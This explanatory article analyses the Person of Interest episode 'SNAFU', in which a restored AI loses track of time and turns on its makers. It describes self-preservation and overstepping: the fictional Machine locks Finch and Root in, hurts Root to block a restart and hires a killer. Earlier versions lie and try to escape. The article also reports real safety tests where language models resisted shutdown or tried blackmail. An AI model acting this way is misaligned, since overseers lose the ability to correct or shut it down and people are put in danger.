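# "SNAFU" (Person of Interest): how a restored AI misjudges its friends and is corrected

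## The episode and the story behind it

"SNAFU" is the second episode of the fifth and last season of *Person of Interest*, an American science-fiction crime drama that Jonathan Nolan created and CBS broadcast from September 2011 to June 2016. It first aired on 9 May 2016 and is the 92nd of 103 episodes. The episode follows an artificial intelligence that its makers have just restored from a compressed copy. The AI mixes up faces, mistakes a stage shooting for a real one and has lost track of time, and it comes to classify the people who built it and work for it as dangerous.

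### The Machine and its numbers

In the story, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government has the right to read emails and monitor phone calls, but there are far more than its analysts could go through. Harold Finch (Michael Emerson), a reclusive billionaire programmer, and his friend Nathan Ingram build a system to help it find terrorists before they act, and sell it to the government for one dollar. The characters call the system the Machine. It uses camera footage, phone calls, GPS positions, electronic payments, emails and social media to work out who people are and what they intend, and to predict violent acts.

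The Machine predicts too many crimes for the government's purposes. It foresees ordinary murders as well as bomb plots, so it sorts its cases into two lists. Federal agents handle the "relevant" cases, which threaten national security. Everything else is "irrelevant", and at first nobody acts on it. Ingram hates this and secretly builds a back door to the irrelevant list, which Finch discovers and shuts off. Then Ingram dies in a bombing. When Finch switches the back door on again the following night, he finds that the Machine had filed his friend under irrelevant. By the time the series opens, Finch has changed his mind about the list, and he hires John Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former special forces soldier and CIA operative, to help him save the people on it.

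The two men get only a social security number. A pay phone rings, and a voice pasted together from different speakers reads out code words. Finch turns these into book titles, looks up the books' Dewey Decimal numbers (the codes libraries use for shelving) and joins the digits into the social security number. It belongs to someone who will soon be the victim or the perpetrator of a violent crime, and the team has to find out which. The novelist Peter Watts (2015), in *Person of Interest*, a long blog post about the series, found this set-up "kinda wonky" until the scripts explained it. Finch trusts nobody, including himself, to spy on everyone all the time, so he built a Machine that can point to a danger without describing it. It leaves out the details that a corrupt official could use against innocent people. "SNAFU" exploits a weakness in this design. A bare number gives the team no reasoning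 to check, so if the Machine is wrong, they find out only when they reach the person it identified.

By season 5 two more people do this work. Root (Amy Acker), whose real name is Samantha Groves, is a hacker who has killed several people. She entered the series hunting for the Machine, which she talks about as a god. The Machine later made her its "analog interface", a person it speaks to directly through an implant in her ear. Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) is a police detective, once corrupt, whom Reese blackmailed into helping. He investigates the numbers without knowing where they come from, because Finch and Reese don't explain the Machine to him until later in the season. A fifth member, Sameen Shaw, is missing, held prisoner by the other side.

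The Machine labels Finch its admin, the person with authority over it, and Reese its primary asset, the main person who acts on its information. Viewers know this because the series often shows the Machine's view, which is surveillance footage with a label and a box around each person. A red box marks a threat.

The other side is Samaritan, a second AI. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence firm, switched it on, and the government accepted it as a replacement for the Machine. Samaritan takes direction from outside and is willing to remove people it expects to disrupt law and order before they have done anything. Finch's team hides from it in a subway station, under false identities. Root's identity changes from job to job and only the Machine can issue a new one, so she cannot safely go above ground while the Machine is down.

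### From the power grid to a briefcase

Before its collapse, the Machine had moved itself into boxes attached to power lines across the national grid. Staff of a company it controlled had installed them under orders not to look inside. In "YHWH", the season 4 finale of May 2015, Samaritan attacks the Machine through the grid and corners it in an electrical substation in Brooklyn. The Machine gives Root instructions, and she and Finch transfer what they can of it from the power lines to a briefcase full of memory chips. To make it fit, they use a compression algorithm by Caleb Phipps, a young programmer whose life Finch once saved.

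According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, an entry in the fans' encyclopedia of the series, the briefcase held the core heuristics, "just enough information to rebuild it". Heuristics are rules of thumb, but here the word means the compressed minimum from which the Machine can be rebuilt, without most of what it had stored. A full backup would restore the system and its records together, as they were when copied, but Finch has much less to work from. Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH* counts 70 chips of 128 gigabytes each, or just under nine terabytes, and supposes that compression let them hold many petabytes. Even if that generous guess is right, the next two episodes treat the contents as incomplete.

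The season 5 opener, "B.S.O.D.", is named after the "blue screen of death" that Windows shows after a fatal error. The briefcase holding the Machine is losing power because its battery was damaged during the escape. Finch connects another power supply, and the Machine begins to unpack itself onto his workstation, which doesn't have room for it. He tries to pull the plug, but this causes an explosion and a fire and damages chips, and he believes the Machine is dead. Root thinks there may be a residual charge. She and Reese bring back 300 PlayStation 3 consoles, which the team links into a makeshift supercomputer, and Reese cools it with liquid nitrogen while the Machine decompresses. Finch asks whether it can see him. After a few seconds, a command prompt opens and code runs down the screen.

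"SNAFU" begins two months after the Machine went down. The Machine runs on consoles, but they are not enough, and it keeps mixing up the team's faces. Finch and Reese therefore steal 64 servers built around graphics processors, the chips that do much of the computing in AI, and Finch wires them up at the subway car that houses the Machine. According to TVmaze's *SNAFU Recap*, he describes the new hardware as the Machine's nervous system. Meanwhile, Root tunnels into the government's surveillance feeds so that the Machine can recover the information it lost. The AI that starts up at full power is therefore an old core on new hardware, with a memory refilled from outside, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the memories go back in the right order.

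### The nightly wipe and the open system

The old Machine and the rebuilt one also differ in memory. Flashbacks in "B.S.O.D." go back to 2006, when Finch was growing uneasy about the Machine's abilities and what might follow if it ever came to see people as threats. He prepared code that would make the Machine delete its memory every night at midnight and rebuild itself 1.618 seconds later with only its core code and the relevant numbers. The Machine found the code before Finch ran it and pleaded with him, but he ran it anyway. Just after midnight, the Machine greeted him and asked if he was its admin.

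Ingram thought this was cruel because "memories make us who we are". Finch answered that letting the Machine evolve beyond its programming was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford". The Machine got around the wipe by inventing a businessman called Ernest Thornhill and using him to run a company whose employees typed its encrypted memories back in. Finch came to regret what he had done, and before he restarted the Machine in 2015, he swore not to do it again.

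The rebuilt Machine is what the characters call an open system. The team can question it directly and get help with the answers, whereas the old one mostly just sent out numbers. It also keeps its memories, including the irrelevant numbers. Three episodes later, in "ShotSeeker", Root uses a computer linked to the Machine to call up the photograph and number of a man from the "SNAFU" list. Under the old rule, that entry would have disappeared at midnight.

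Finch does not like leaving the system open. Early in "SNAFU" he tells Root to be careful with it and says he will close it again if the new numbers prove sound. She replies that they nearly died last time. *This week, Person Of Interest explores the big questions*, Alexa Planje's review for The A.V. Club, describes this choice as one of the team's main dilemmas and adds that the Machine has changed, so the team no longer knows what it would be opening or closing. By the end of the episode Finch agrees to leave the system open for now, but he closes it again later in the season.

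### What happens in "SNAFU"

Finch runs a surveillance test, and the Machine mistakes Root for Fusco and Reese for Finch. After the theft of the servers, the team restarts it. This time it identifies Reese correctly, notes that he is responsible for the deaths and disappearances of 62 people, and sends thirty numbers through the pay phone. Reese bursts in on a suspected school bomber and finds a teenager who phoned in a threat to escape a maths test. Fusco finds that his suspected gunman is an actor in a play. Finch and Root ask the Machine to review their pasts and Reese's. It goes through their violent acts, marks all three as threats and locks Finch and Root in the subway car. Root breaks a window and disconnects the Machine's control of the doors, and it sends a painful signal through her implant. Reese, working through the list, dismisses Jeff Blackwell, a house painter and ex-convict,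 as harmless. He then meets Laurie Granger, a nervous visitor from Tulsa, who follows him into the street and starts shooting. The Machine has hired her to kill him. Root has Finch anaesthetise her so that the Machine cannot use her pain against him. Alone with the Machine, Finch learns that it is constantly reliving the 42 times he shut it down, and he shows it the people they have saved together. It recognises him as admin and apologises, but it paid Granger in advance and cannot call her off, so Reese has to disarm her. Fusco rescues a gambler's family from Lithuanian gangsters, and the team meets for a picnic in Central Park. In the last scene, Blackwell goes looking for work, and Mona, a recruiter for Samaritan, offers him a job.

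### Reception in 2016 and standing in 2026

Lucas O'Connor wrote the episode, and Chris Fisher, an executive producer on the series, directed it. The title is US Army slang from the Second World War, short for "Situation Normal: All Fucked Up". According to Person of Interest Wiki's *SNAFU*, the word has also come to mean a mess that somebody can still fix, which fits the plot.

About 5.80 million people watched the first broadcast of "SNAFU", down from 7.35 million for the season opener six days earlier. The day of the week probably explains more of the drop than the episode's content does. CBS aired the opener on a Tuesday and "SNAFU" on a Monday, and the next episode, shown the following night, drew 7.34 million. Viewers who recorded "SNAFU" and watched it within a week brought its total to 8.27 million.

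Most critics liked it, largely because it was funny. Matt Fowler of IGN gave it 8.6 out of 10 and called it the show's funniest episode to date. Planje gave it an A− at The A.V. Club and was glad that the damage to the Machine had real consequences. Chancellor Agard of *Entertainment Weekly* liked the idea too but complained that the episode slowed the season while the shape of the war against Samaritan was still unclear. The face-swapping scene at the start had been shown at New York Comic-Con the previous October. The reviewer in SpoilerTV's *Person of Interest* (2016) had assumed it was a promotional joke and would not be part of the story.

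CBS had decided before the season began that it would be the last. Kieran Fisher (2026), in *Person Of Interest* for TVLine, writes that the network ended the show because it shared the profits with Warner Bros. and only broke even. He also reports that fans generally think the series ended at the right time, though he relies on a few Reddit comments for this.

The series' reputation has held up, and the fifteenth anniversary of its first broadcast brought new tributes. Motamayor's *15 Years Ago Today* (SlashFilm, 2026) ranks it among the best science-fiction shows of the 2010s and calls its thoughts on AI prescient. Anniversary pieces are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, because enthusiasts write them. But in the week of the finale, Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* had already placed it among the best science-fiction series ever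 broadcast. A year before that, Watts had called it perhaps the most "well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had seen.

The comparison with real AI systems is newer. In *Person of Interest (Vigilados), una gran serie sobre la vigilancia sin límites*, published on the Spanish blog Microsiervos on 7 October, Wicho (2026) finds the series much more relevant now than when it premiered. He mentions ChatGPT and the use of AI to choose targets in war, and asks whether people can hand decisions to an AI when they are unsure that it shares their needs. The article's picture shows Finch and Root under surveillance and tagged as threats, and is very probably a still from "SNAFU".

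## What the Machine gets wrong: faces, context and time

The restored Machine has three faults. It puts the wrong names to faces, it takes staged and empty threats for real ones, and it doesn't know when anything happened. The characters run into these faults in that order. The last two are separate, because a Machine that knew when events happened could still mistake a murder in a play for a real one, but the characters treat them as one problem for a good part of the episode.

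### Faces

In the opening surveillance test, the Machine cannot at first identify Finch, and then it mistakes Root for Fusco and Reese for Finch. Viewers see the characters as the Machine does, so the actors play one another's parts. Uproxx's *The Machine turns against the ‘Person of Interest’ team* (2016) mentions that they also wear one another's clothes. Kevin Chapman, who normally plays Fusco, greets the Machine as Root would. Jim Caviezel eats a burger as Fusco. Michael Emerson plays a menacing Reese and a relaxed Root, and Amy Acker plays all four roles, at one point simultaneously. SpoilerTV's reviewer realized from a shot of Finch and Root at the monitors that the audience was seeing something the two of them were not.

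The scene, which most reviewers discussed as a contest of impressions, also shows the fault fairly exactly. The voices, jokes and habits belong to the right person, and only the face is wrong. That suggests the Machine still knows what Root is like but fails to match her body to her file.

Finch and Root blame a lack of computing power, and they seem to be right. Once the stolen servers are running, the Machine picks Reese out of the crowd in Times Square, lists his dead parents and sister along with the 62 deaths and disappearances, then names everyone in sight. An unpleasant side effect of the repair is that the Machine can now connect Reese's past with the man on the screen, which it could not do while it mistook him for Finch.

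### Thirty numbers

Most accounts put thirty people on the list Finch takes down at the pay phone, but The Workprint's *‘Person of Interest’: “SNAFU” Review* (2016) gives 29. The difference may be due to Laurie Granger, the woman who later shoots at Reese. Person of Interest Wiki includes her in the thirty, while in TVmaze's recap her number arrives in a separate call, after the Machine has locked Finch and Root in.

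When Reese and Fusco start sorting the list at the precinct, 27 people remain on it. Twenty-one are dead and four are fictional characters. The other two, Granger and the gambler Gerald Mancini, may be in danger.

The cases they have already followed up show what the Machine is missing. The Machine is right that the schoolboy phoned in a bomb threat, but he never meant to bomb anything. The actor did point a gun at someone, but he was performing in a play in front of an audience. An earlier episode listed the factors the Machine uses to assess a possible perpetrator: motivation, predisposition, acquisition, proximity, capability and resistance. The actor would seem threatening on several of these, since he has something that looks like a weapon and his "victim" is a few feet away, but he has no motive. A system that registered the visible factors and missed his lack of motive would flag him,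 though this is an interpretation that the episode doesn't confirm.

The fictional characters are harder to explain, because a fictional character shouldn't have a social security number. They are probably best read as a joke about a system that can't distinguish stories from reports.

Root concludes from the false alarms that the Machine isn't processing context, the surrounding facts that determine what an act means. She is right about the schoolboy and the actor, but her diagnosis fits most of the list badly. Carlo Breda, for instance, was a mobster who died in 1965. Finch had used his case years earlier to teach the Machine about good and evil, and now it presents him as a new number. The Machine has mistaken a real past event for a current one, rather than misread anyone's intentions. It makes the same mistake with Jeff Blackwell, the house painter, who killed someone twelve years ago,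 by driving drunk according to TVmaze.

The time of an event is also part of its context, so Root's word loosely covers these cases. They would need different remedies, though. A date would resolve the Breda case at once, but it would not help with the actor, whose shooting takes place that same night.

The bad list also does harm beyond wasting an afternoon. Five of the 21 dead are recent suicides, and the two men notice that suicides in the city are rising while homicides fall. Reese dismisses the trend. With so many absurd entries on the list, he has little reason to examine the odd ones closely.

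### Day ℝ

Finch works out fairly early that the Machine can't tell past from present. The errors that break into the opening titles and the start of the flashbacks are hints of this. He doesn't ask the Machine what day it is until late in the episode, when he is alone with it, and it answers "Day ℝ".

The Machine normally counts its days in whole numbers. Day 1 is 1 January 2002, when Finch began training the version that lasted. According to the Person of Interest Wiki's history of the Machine, he tests it with a game of hide and seek on Day 47, and Nathan Ingram dies on Day 3191. By the same count, "SNAFU" should fall around Day 4935, two months after the Machine went down in May 2015.

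ℝ is the mathematical symbol for the set of all real numbers, though the reviewer at The Workprint wondered whether it meant infinity. The set contains every whole number, positive and negative, every fraction, and all the numbers in between that no fraction can express, such as π. Together they form a continuous line. An ordinary day count is one point on that line, but the Machine has answered with the whole line. The joke is imperfect because real numbers have an order (3 comes before 4), and the Machine's memories have lost theirs.

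The Machine cannot tell how long ago an act happened, because it knows neither the date of the act nor today's date. It cannot place its memories on a timeline, and it treats archived recordings and live feeds as if they were all happening now.

Two reviewers described this slightly differently. Mark Greig (2016) wrote in *Person of Interest: SNAFU*, at Doux Reviews, that the Machine sees the team only for who they were. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) describes it as "living every moment of time at once", which is closer to what ℝ means. But if everything is happening now, the Machine should see its friends saving people as well as killing them. Losing track of dates can't explain why it counts only the violence. That depends on what it looks for in their files.

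### The woman who looks like Grace

One puzzle doesn't clearly belong to any of the three faults. During the Times Square test, Finch sees a woman who looks like Grace, his former fiancée, who lives in Italy. He sees her again in the theatre audience, on a feed where the Machine is blurring some of the faces, and she gets up and leaves. Root points out that Finch hasn't slept and asks if he might be imagining things, and he admits he isn't sure. After the Machine recovers, he has it show him the real Grace and asks why it showed her to him before, but it doesn't understand what he means.

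Greig asks whether the fault was the Machine's or Finch's, and the episode never settles it. An old recording of Grace, shown as live, would fit Day ℝ, but it fits the theatre less well, because the woman there is apparently watching the same performance that Fusco has gone to investigate. The blurred faces suggest that the Machine's face recognition may not have fully recovered, so it could have put Grace's face on a stranger. Or Finch, tired and lonely, may have seen a red-haired woman and mistaken her for Grace. The Machine's denial doesn't help much, because a system with scrambled memories might not remember what it had displayed.

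### Is this corrupted training?

Day ℝ occurs because the Machine's records, though true, have lost their dates. "Corrupted training" is a natural label for this, but it could wrongly suggest that someone fed the Machine false data or taught it bad rules.

In season 2, a former CIA operative, Kara Stanton, uploads a virus for Decima, the firm that later switches on Samaritan. The virus overwhelms the Machine with false data to force a hard reset, and four people die because their numbers don't arrive in time. In "SNAFU", by contrast, the data is genuine. Root has refilled the Machine's memory from government feeds, and the violence it finds there really happened. Regular viewers will have seen it, since the clips come from eleven scenes in earlier episodes. The Machine also pulls up the theft of the servers from the beginning of "SNAFU" itself, and nothing marks that clip as newer than the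 rest.

Bad lessons are a better explanation, but they can't alone account for why the Machine turns on Reese and Root now. Finch taught it early on to sort people into victims and perpetrators, which he comes to think was too simple. Yet it then worked with Reese for years and with Root for a good while. The missing dates aren't the only change, since the Machine also keeps memories that Finch used to erase. But remembering more doesn't by itself make an old killing look recent.

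According to the Person of Interest Wiki, the Machine lost its sense of time when it was compressed and decompressed. The plot offers little more explanation. Surveillance footage usually carries a time stamp, but viewers have to accept that the Machine can't use it.

A small calculation shows how much damage a missing date can do. It is an illustration, and nothing in the series suggests that the Machine works this way. Suppose a system adds up a person's violent acts but lets old ones fade, so that each act's weight halves every two years:

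weight = (1/2)^(age in years ÷ 2)

The system raises the alarm when the total goes above 2. If someone killed four people four years ago, the weight of each killing has halved twice, to 0.25, so the total is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and there is no alarm. If the system loses the dates and treats every act as happening today, the same rule gives each killing its full weight of 1, and the total is 4, twice the alarm level. The system then can't distinguish this person from someone who killed four people this morning.

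Putting the dates back would help Reese a lot without clearing him. Even if all 62 deaths and disappearances in his file were four years old, the total would still be 15.5, and he would need almost six more years of good behaviour to bring it down to 2. To clear him, the Machine would also have to consider why he did these things, or what he has done since.

### Language models and the date

Real AI systems get the date wrong too. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a vast amount of text written over many years, much of it undated. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) suspected that this leaves models with "a chaotic sense of time". They collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023, depending on the year. When they put these questions to LLaMa2, whose training text ran to September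 2022, its answers best matched the facts of 2019.

Zhao and colleagues next gave the model extra training on questions paired with the answers for 2022. Its score for that year rose by up to 62%, even though the questions didn't mention a date. The researchers had chosen training questions that the model already had some chance of getting right, so most of the gain probably came from knowledge it already had. This is the nearest real counterpart to the Machine's trouble. Both systems hold true information, with no reliable way to tell which of it is current. The researchers also use a fading weight like the one above, but to mark answers rather than judge people, so an answer three years out of date gets about half marks.

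LLaMa2 is an old model now, and developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Even so, some newer models have had trouble accepting the date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 before its release and could not convince it that the year was 2025. In his account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he showed the model articles and pictures, and it accused him of faking them with AI and listed the supposed giveaways. Karpathy thought his version had an out-of-date system prompt, and he had forgotten to turn on web search. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date.

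An old prompt can't be the whole explanation. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, got similar behaviour when the prompt contained the correct date. In its reasoning, Gemini 3 classified her factual newsletter as fiction set in the future, then returned its edits without telling her. The problem persisted in February 2026. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user describes asking the model who leads the US Department of War. It answered correctly, but its reasoning had raised the possibility that the 2026 news reports were "alternate reality or satire". These are anecdotes about one model, and the same user says it nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually.

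*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It measured a model's idea of the present in two ways. The first was to ask the model for the year. The second was to give it the words "In 1960 there", or the same phrase with another year, and see whether it continued with a past-tense verb like "was" or with "is" or "will". The year at which the model stops favoring the past tense is the year it treats as the present.

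A model can report the date correctly while using verb tenses that fit a different year. The researchers trained a small model to use a year given in its prompt, then tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250. When they asked it for the year, it gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time. Its verbs matched that year only 1.7% of the time and never put the present outside the years 2019 to 2030. Larger models did better on the verbs, but even the best of them matched the stated year only about half the time. The Machine is at least candid about its condition when Finch asks. His remedy is a series of past rescues in order, rather than a date.

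The comparison with language models is imperfect. A language model that is wrong about the date usually works from a particular date near the end of its training text, whereas the Machine has no present date at all. Their mistakes can also be opposites. Gemini 3 took real news for fiction, while the Machine takes a stage play for a shooting and a death in 1965 for a new case. Van Adrichem and colleagues were studying verb tenses, which is very different from deciding whether a man with Reese's past is dangerous today.

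## Why the Machine treats its friends as threats

The Machine already knows about the 62 deaths and disappearances linked to Reese when it gives Finch the thirty numbers, and it keeps working for him. It openly turns on the team only after Finch and Root ask it to review their own histories. They ask because the Machine has just sent Reese after a schoolboy and Fusco after an actor, and they hope to repair it. They think it may learn to put violence in context by looking at three people it should know well.

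### From the context check to the hired killer

The Machine goes through the people the three have shot and the trouble they have caused, then puts red boxes around all three and shuts them out of its system. It then closes the doors of the subway car with Finch and Root inside. It leaves Fusco alone, although he used to be corrupt, perhaps because nobody asked about him.

In TVmaze's order of events, the pay phone outside rings next, and Root has to smash a window to reach it. The call gives the number of Laurie Granger, whom the Machine has hired to kill Reese. The Machine is still doing its old job of warning the team about planned murders, even one it has arranged itself.

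Root disconnects the wireless receiver that lets the Machine control the doors. She then suggests restarting the Machine in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of a system so that someone can repair the rest. The Machine hears her and sends painful feedback through her cochlear implant. The Workprint describes her as overjoyed at first, because she thinks the Machine is talking to her again. When Finch approaches the monitor, the Machine repeats the attack to keep him from the controls.

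Meanwhile, Granger has found Reese at the precinct. Root discovers that Granger's entire digital life is fake. Reese thinks she has special forces training, though the Person of Interest Wiki calls her an amateur. The Machine can still plan despite its damaged judgment. Greig notes that it organised all this within hours of deciding that the three were threats, and finds it as ruthlessly efficient as Samaritan.

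### The argument behind the red boxes

No character lays out the Machine's reasoning in full. Pieced together from what it shows Finch and Root, it runs roughly like this:

1. These people have killed.
2. People who kill are threats.
3. The killing is happening now.
4. They mean to alter the Machine or shut it down.
5. The Machine may use force against a threat.

Reese and Root have both killed people. The Machine holds several acts against Root, including the killing of Denton Weeks, one of the officials who dealt with Ingram over the Machine. She argues that Weeks was a security risk, which is roughly how the Machine now sees her. It also brings up her killing of Martine Rousseau, a Samaritan agent who had kidnapped and tortured her. A third clip shows Elizabeth Bridges, whom Finch and Reese stopped Root from killing.

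The charge fits Finch less well. In a flashback to 2010 in the episode "Karma", he builds a bomb to kill Alicia Corwin, an official he blames for Ingram's death, but decides not to use it. In "SNAFU", the Machine shows him his attacks on the Machine itself. He has switched off an AI 42 times, but unless that counts as killing, the Machine has shown him no killing of his own.

The Machine's claim that the killing is happening now is false. It makes this mistake because it has lost its dates, which leaves it on Day ℝ.

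The Machine is right that Finch and Root mean to alter it or shut it down. Finch has already shut it down once in this episode, over the mixed-up faces. He has told Root that he will close the open system if the numbers prove sound, and now she is proposing a restart. He even tells Root that he would choose her life over the Machine's. Telltale TV points out that she won't accept this because she puts the Machine before herself. But the Machine treats a repair and a killing as the same thing. Finch and Root want to restart it because they need it working, and Root cannot safely leave the subway without it. SpoilerTV's reviewer compares the Machine to a sick person who refuses to accept that anything is wrong.

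The Machine's premise that it may use force is the hardest to trace. In a 2003 flashback in "If-Then-Else", Finch uses a chess lesson to teach the Machine that nobody is more important than anyone else. When Finch plans to bomb Corwin's car, the Machine tries to talk him out of it. It may have picked up the idea that force is allowed from watching the team, who regularly shoot people to protect others. Finch tells Reese that he taught the Machine to be good "by example" while the two are on their way to put on masks, break into a building and steal servers.

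RazorFine's *Person of Interest – SNAFU* calls the Machine's conclusion logical and says it sends the assassin only because it is trying to follow what Finch taught it. That explanation fits the red boxes but not the contract on Reese. By Finch's own rule, someone who arranges a murder is a perpetrator, so the Machine would have to mark itself as a threat.

Another gap in the argument is that it uses "threat" in two senses. Reese's record makes him look dangerous to people, while Finch's makes him look dangerous to the Machine. The series uses the same red box for both. In "Prophets", a season 4 episode, Finch's box is yellow, which marks someone who knows about the system, and turns red as he takes a hammer to the computer. TV Tropes' *Prophets* takes the red to mean a threat to the system.

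The Machine tries to have Reese killed, although nothing in his 62 cases suggests that he would harm it and he helped bring it back after its collapse. Finch, who has shut it down 42 times, only gets locked in a subway car. Perhaps the Machine has no better way of hurting Finch, who doesn't have an implant. Either way, the fear of a shutdown can justify force against Finch and Root at most, so the attack on Reese must rest on the belief that he is a killer and on the Machine's rule about what killers are.

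### Victims and perpetrators

That rule comes from Finch. In a flashback, he teaches the young Machine which kinds of human behaviour are unacceptable, explains that there are victims and perpetrators, and tells it to separate the bad people from the good. When he later asks it to call off the killer and reminds it that he was its teacher, it plays this lesson back to him.

TVmaze's recap dates the lesson to 1997, which is very doubtful. Late 2001 or soon afterwards is a better guess, because the Machine was a response to the September 2001 attacks and Person of Interest Wiki dates Finch's tests of early versions to October to December of that year. The recap may be wrong, or the screen may have shown a scrambled date, since errors appear at the start of this episode's flashbacks.

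The Workprint's review compares the Machine in this lesson to Anubis, the Egyptian god who weighs the hearts of the dead against a feather. A heavy heart fails the test. Finch pleads for Reese by saying he has "the heaviest heart of all of us", which would condemn him by that standard.

Finch's two categories worked well enough for sorting numbers, because the team then went out and checked, but they work much less well for judging the team itself. Someone who shoots a gunman to save a stranger looks like a perpetrator on a silent surveillance clip, but he is neither a victim nor what Finch meant by a perpetrator. The blogger Mark Oshiro (2017), in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’: S05E02*, blames the Machine's early lessons for its verdict and finds it ironic that Finch, who once had to stop the Machine from learning, now desperately needs it to learn.

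Telltale TV concludes that the Machine cannot judge people by facts and figures and has to consider emotion, struggle and intent. But intent is also a fact, only harder to see on camera. Considering it helps Reese's case, because he killed on the CIA's orders and later came to question them, but it does little for Root's, because she had thought about Weeks and meant to kill him.

### Why lost time is not enough

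Without dates, Reese's rescues should seem as current to the Machine as his killings. That might well confuse it about him, but it would have no reason to choose the red box.

The weighting example from the discussion of Day ℝ can be extended to show this. Suppose the system also takes off one point for every person someone saves, and lets old rescues fade at the same rate as old killings. Take an imaginary man with 62 killings and 80 rescues. Without dates, everything counts in full, and his score is 62 − 80 = −18, far below the alarm level. He gets a score of 62 only if the rescues count for nothing. (A real assessment shouldn't cancel deaths against rescues like this. The rescues matter because they are evidence of what he is likely to do next.)

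So the Machine must also be counting only harm. The clip of Elizabeth Bridges is good evidence. Root was about to shoot her when Finch and Reese stepped in, so the incident contains both an attempted murder and a rescue. The Machine counts it against Root, and Finch has to explain the rest of the incident.

According to Person of Interest Wiki, an instinct for self-preservation made the Machine pick out every violent act the three had committed. The early lesson explains this at least as well, because Finch built the system to look for violence and gave it two categories for the people involved, neither of them for those who come to help. Normally, the Machine could weigh its years of work with the team against that rule. When it lost the order of events, it fell back on the rule.

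### The 42 versions Finch destroyed

The Machine's fear of Finch has a longer history, told in "Prophets", which was broadcast in October 2014. The Machine that viewers know is the 43rd version, and in "SNAFU" it relives the 42 times Finch shut it down. Lucas O'Connor wrote both episodes, so the match between the numbers is probably deliberate.

The flashbacks in "Prophets" show three of the failures. On 13 October 2001, Finch is teaching an early version about morality when he notices a line of code that he didn't write. When he asks who added it, the AI says the admin did. Finch is the admin, so he knows it is lying and kills it. On 29 November, another version locks Ingram out because it accepts only Finch, then tries to escape through Ingram's laptop. Finch can't stop it from the keyboard, so he pulls the plug. On 31 December, he tests several versions to see which works best, and they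 try to destroy one another. The last one overheats a server to start a fire so that the fire-suppression gas will suffocate Finch, and he picks up the hammer.

Finch tells Ingram that he will try again the next day and that he has to teach the Machine to care. Years later he tells Root about the surviving version: "One, and I could only bring it to heel by crippling it." By his account, the other 42 had all tried to trick or kill him. The Machine's footage of Finch attacking it is real, but a fair record would also include the lie, the escape and the fire, which make his use of the hammer look more like self-defence.

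It is unclear how the 43rd version can relive what happened to the others. TVmaze describes a single system that Finch shut down and rebooted, but "Prophets" treats the versions as separate attempts, some running side by side. The Machine may have inherited their code or their recordings. Its count of 42 also leaves out the nightly memory wipes, which must have numbered more than two thousand. This is odd, because the Machine begged Finch not to start them.

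The reviewer sunbunny wrote in *Person of Interest: Prophets* (Doux Reviews, 2014) that they loved the episode but felt that the 43 versions rewrote the past, because Finch had earlier seemed to trust the Machine as long as it had no memory and was under his control. One of his worries in the older flashbacks was that it had become too attached to him.

Greg Plageman, who ran the series with Nolan, describes the distrust as lasting. In TV Insider's *‘Person of Interest’ Bosses on the Premiere’s Format Twist, Machine Drama*, he says that Root's quarrel with Finch has always been over the limits Finch put on the Machine, and calls it "an issue of trust". He compares Finch to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the building of the first atomic bomb, and says Finch cannot see how to release something more intelligent than people without ensuring that a human stays in control. Plageman likewise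 says in The A.V. Club's *The exec producers of Person Of Interest suspect Facebook will destroy the world* that Finch put a limiter on the Machine because he was never comfortable with the idea of a superintelligence.

Plageman was talking about the season as a whole and doesn't explain the red boxes, but his account makes the breakdown look less like an accident. Finch limited the Machine because earlier versions had attacked him, and what he did to those versions is part of the reason it attacks his friends.

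### Damage, self-defence, trauma or a fair verdict

The Machine is clearly malfunctioning, since its hostility ends once Finch restores its sense of the order of events. But a malfunction alone doesn't explain why it treats its friends as threats, because a broken system might instead have marked strangers as threats, or nobody.

SpoilerTV's reviewer sees the Machine's behaviour as self-defence, because it had realised that Finch and Root planned to change it or turn it off. Church (2016), in *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 2 Review*, similarly thinks the Machine took their past acts as threats to its existence. The attack on Root's implant fits this explanation very well, as it comes right after she suggests a restart, and Root says that the Machine is scared of them. The red boxes and the locked doors fit less well because they come before anyone mentions safe mode, although the Machine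 might have remembered the earlier shutdown. Locking the doors also trapped the two supposed attackers in the subway car, right beside the Machine's own servers.

In safety tests in 2025 and 2026, some real language models also interfered with shutdowns that got in the way of their task, sometimes after an explicit instruction to allow them. In invented office scenarios, several models tried blackmail to prevent their replacement. This resembles the moment when the Machine overhears Root and acts to stop her, although the models resisted without first mistaking a friend for a murderer. But the scenarios were artificial, clearer instructions often reduced the behaviour, and it is disputed whether the models were protecting themselves or just trying to finish the job.

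Greig asks whether an AI can have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People with PTSD may relive a past event as though it were happening again, and they often see danger where there is none. The Machine does both, and when Finch promises never to hurt it again, it tells him that he is hurting it now. This doesn't show that it feels anything, because a system with undated records could behave the same way without suffering. Finch has PTSD too, in Telltale TV's view, because Root once kidnapped and threatened him. He remembers it, but unlike the Machine, he knows that it is over, and he can share a subway station with her.

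The most uncomfortable reading is that the Machine has judged its friends fairly. When Finch says that it thinks they are monsters, Root answers, "Maybe she's right." Oshiro takes this seriously and wonders whether some of what they did was ever reasonably justified. The killing of Weeks, at least, may not have been. But a red box is a warning about what someone is going to do, and being guilty of an old killing doesn't settle that. Even after the Machine has marked Root as a threat and attacked her, she lets Finch make her unconscious so that he can get close enough to save it.

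## How Finch corrects the Machine, and what stays wrong

After Root cuts the Machine's control of the doors, she and Finch can leave the subway car, but they have nowhere safe to go. Samaritan would kill Root above ground, Finch won't leave without her, and Reese can't come to the station without revealing its location. When Finch wonders what happens if they have to choose between the Machine and themselves, Root answers that the Machine is their only chance of survival. So they have to repair it while it watches them and fights back.

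### Restart, break in or talk

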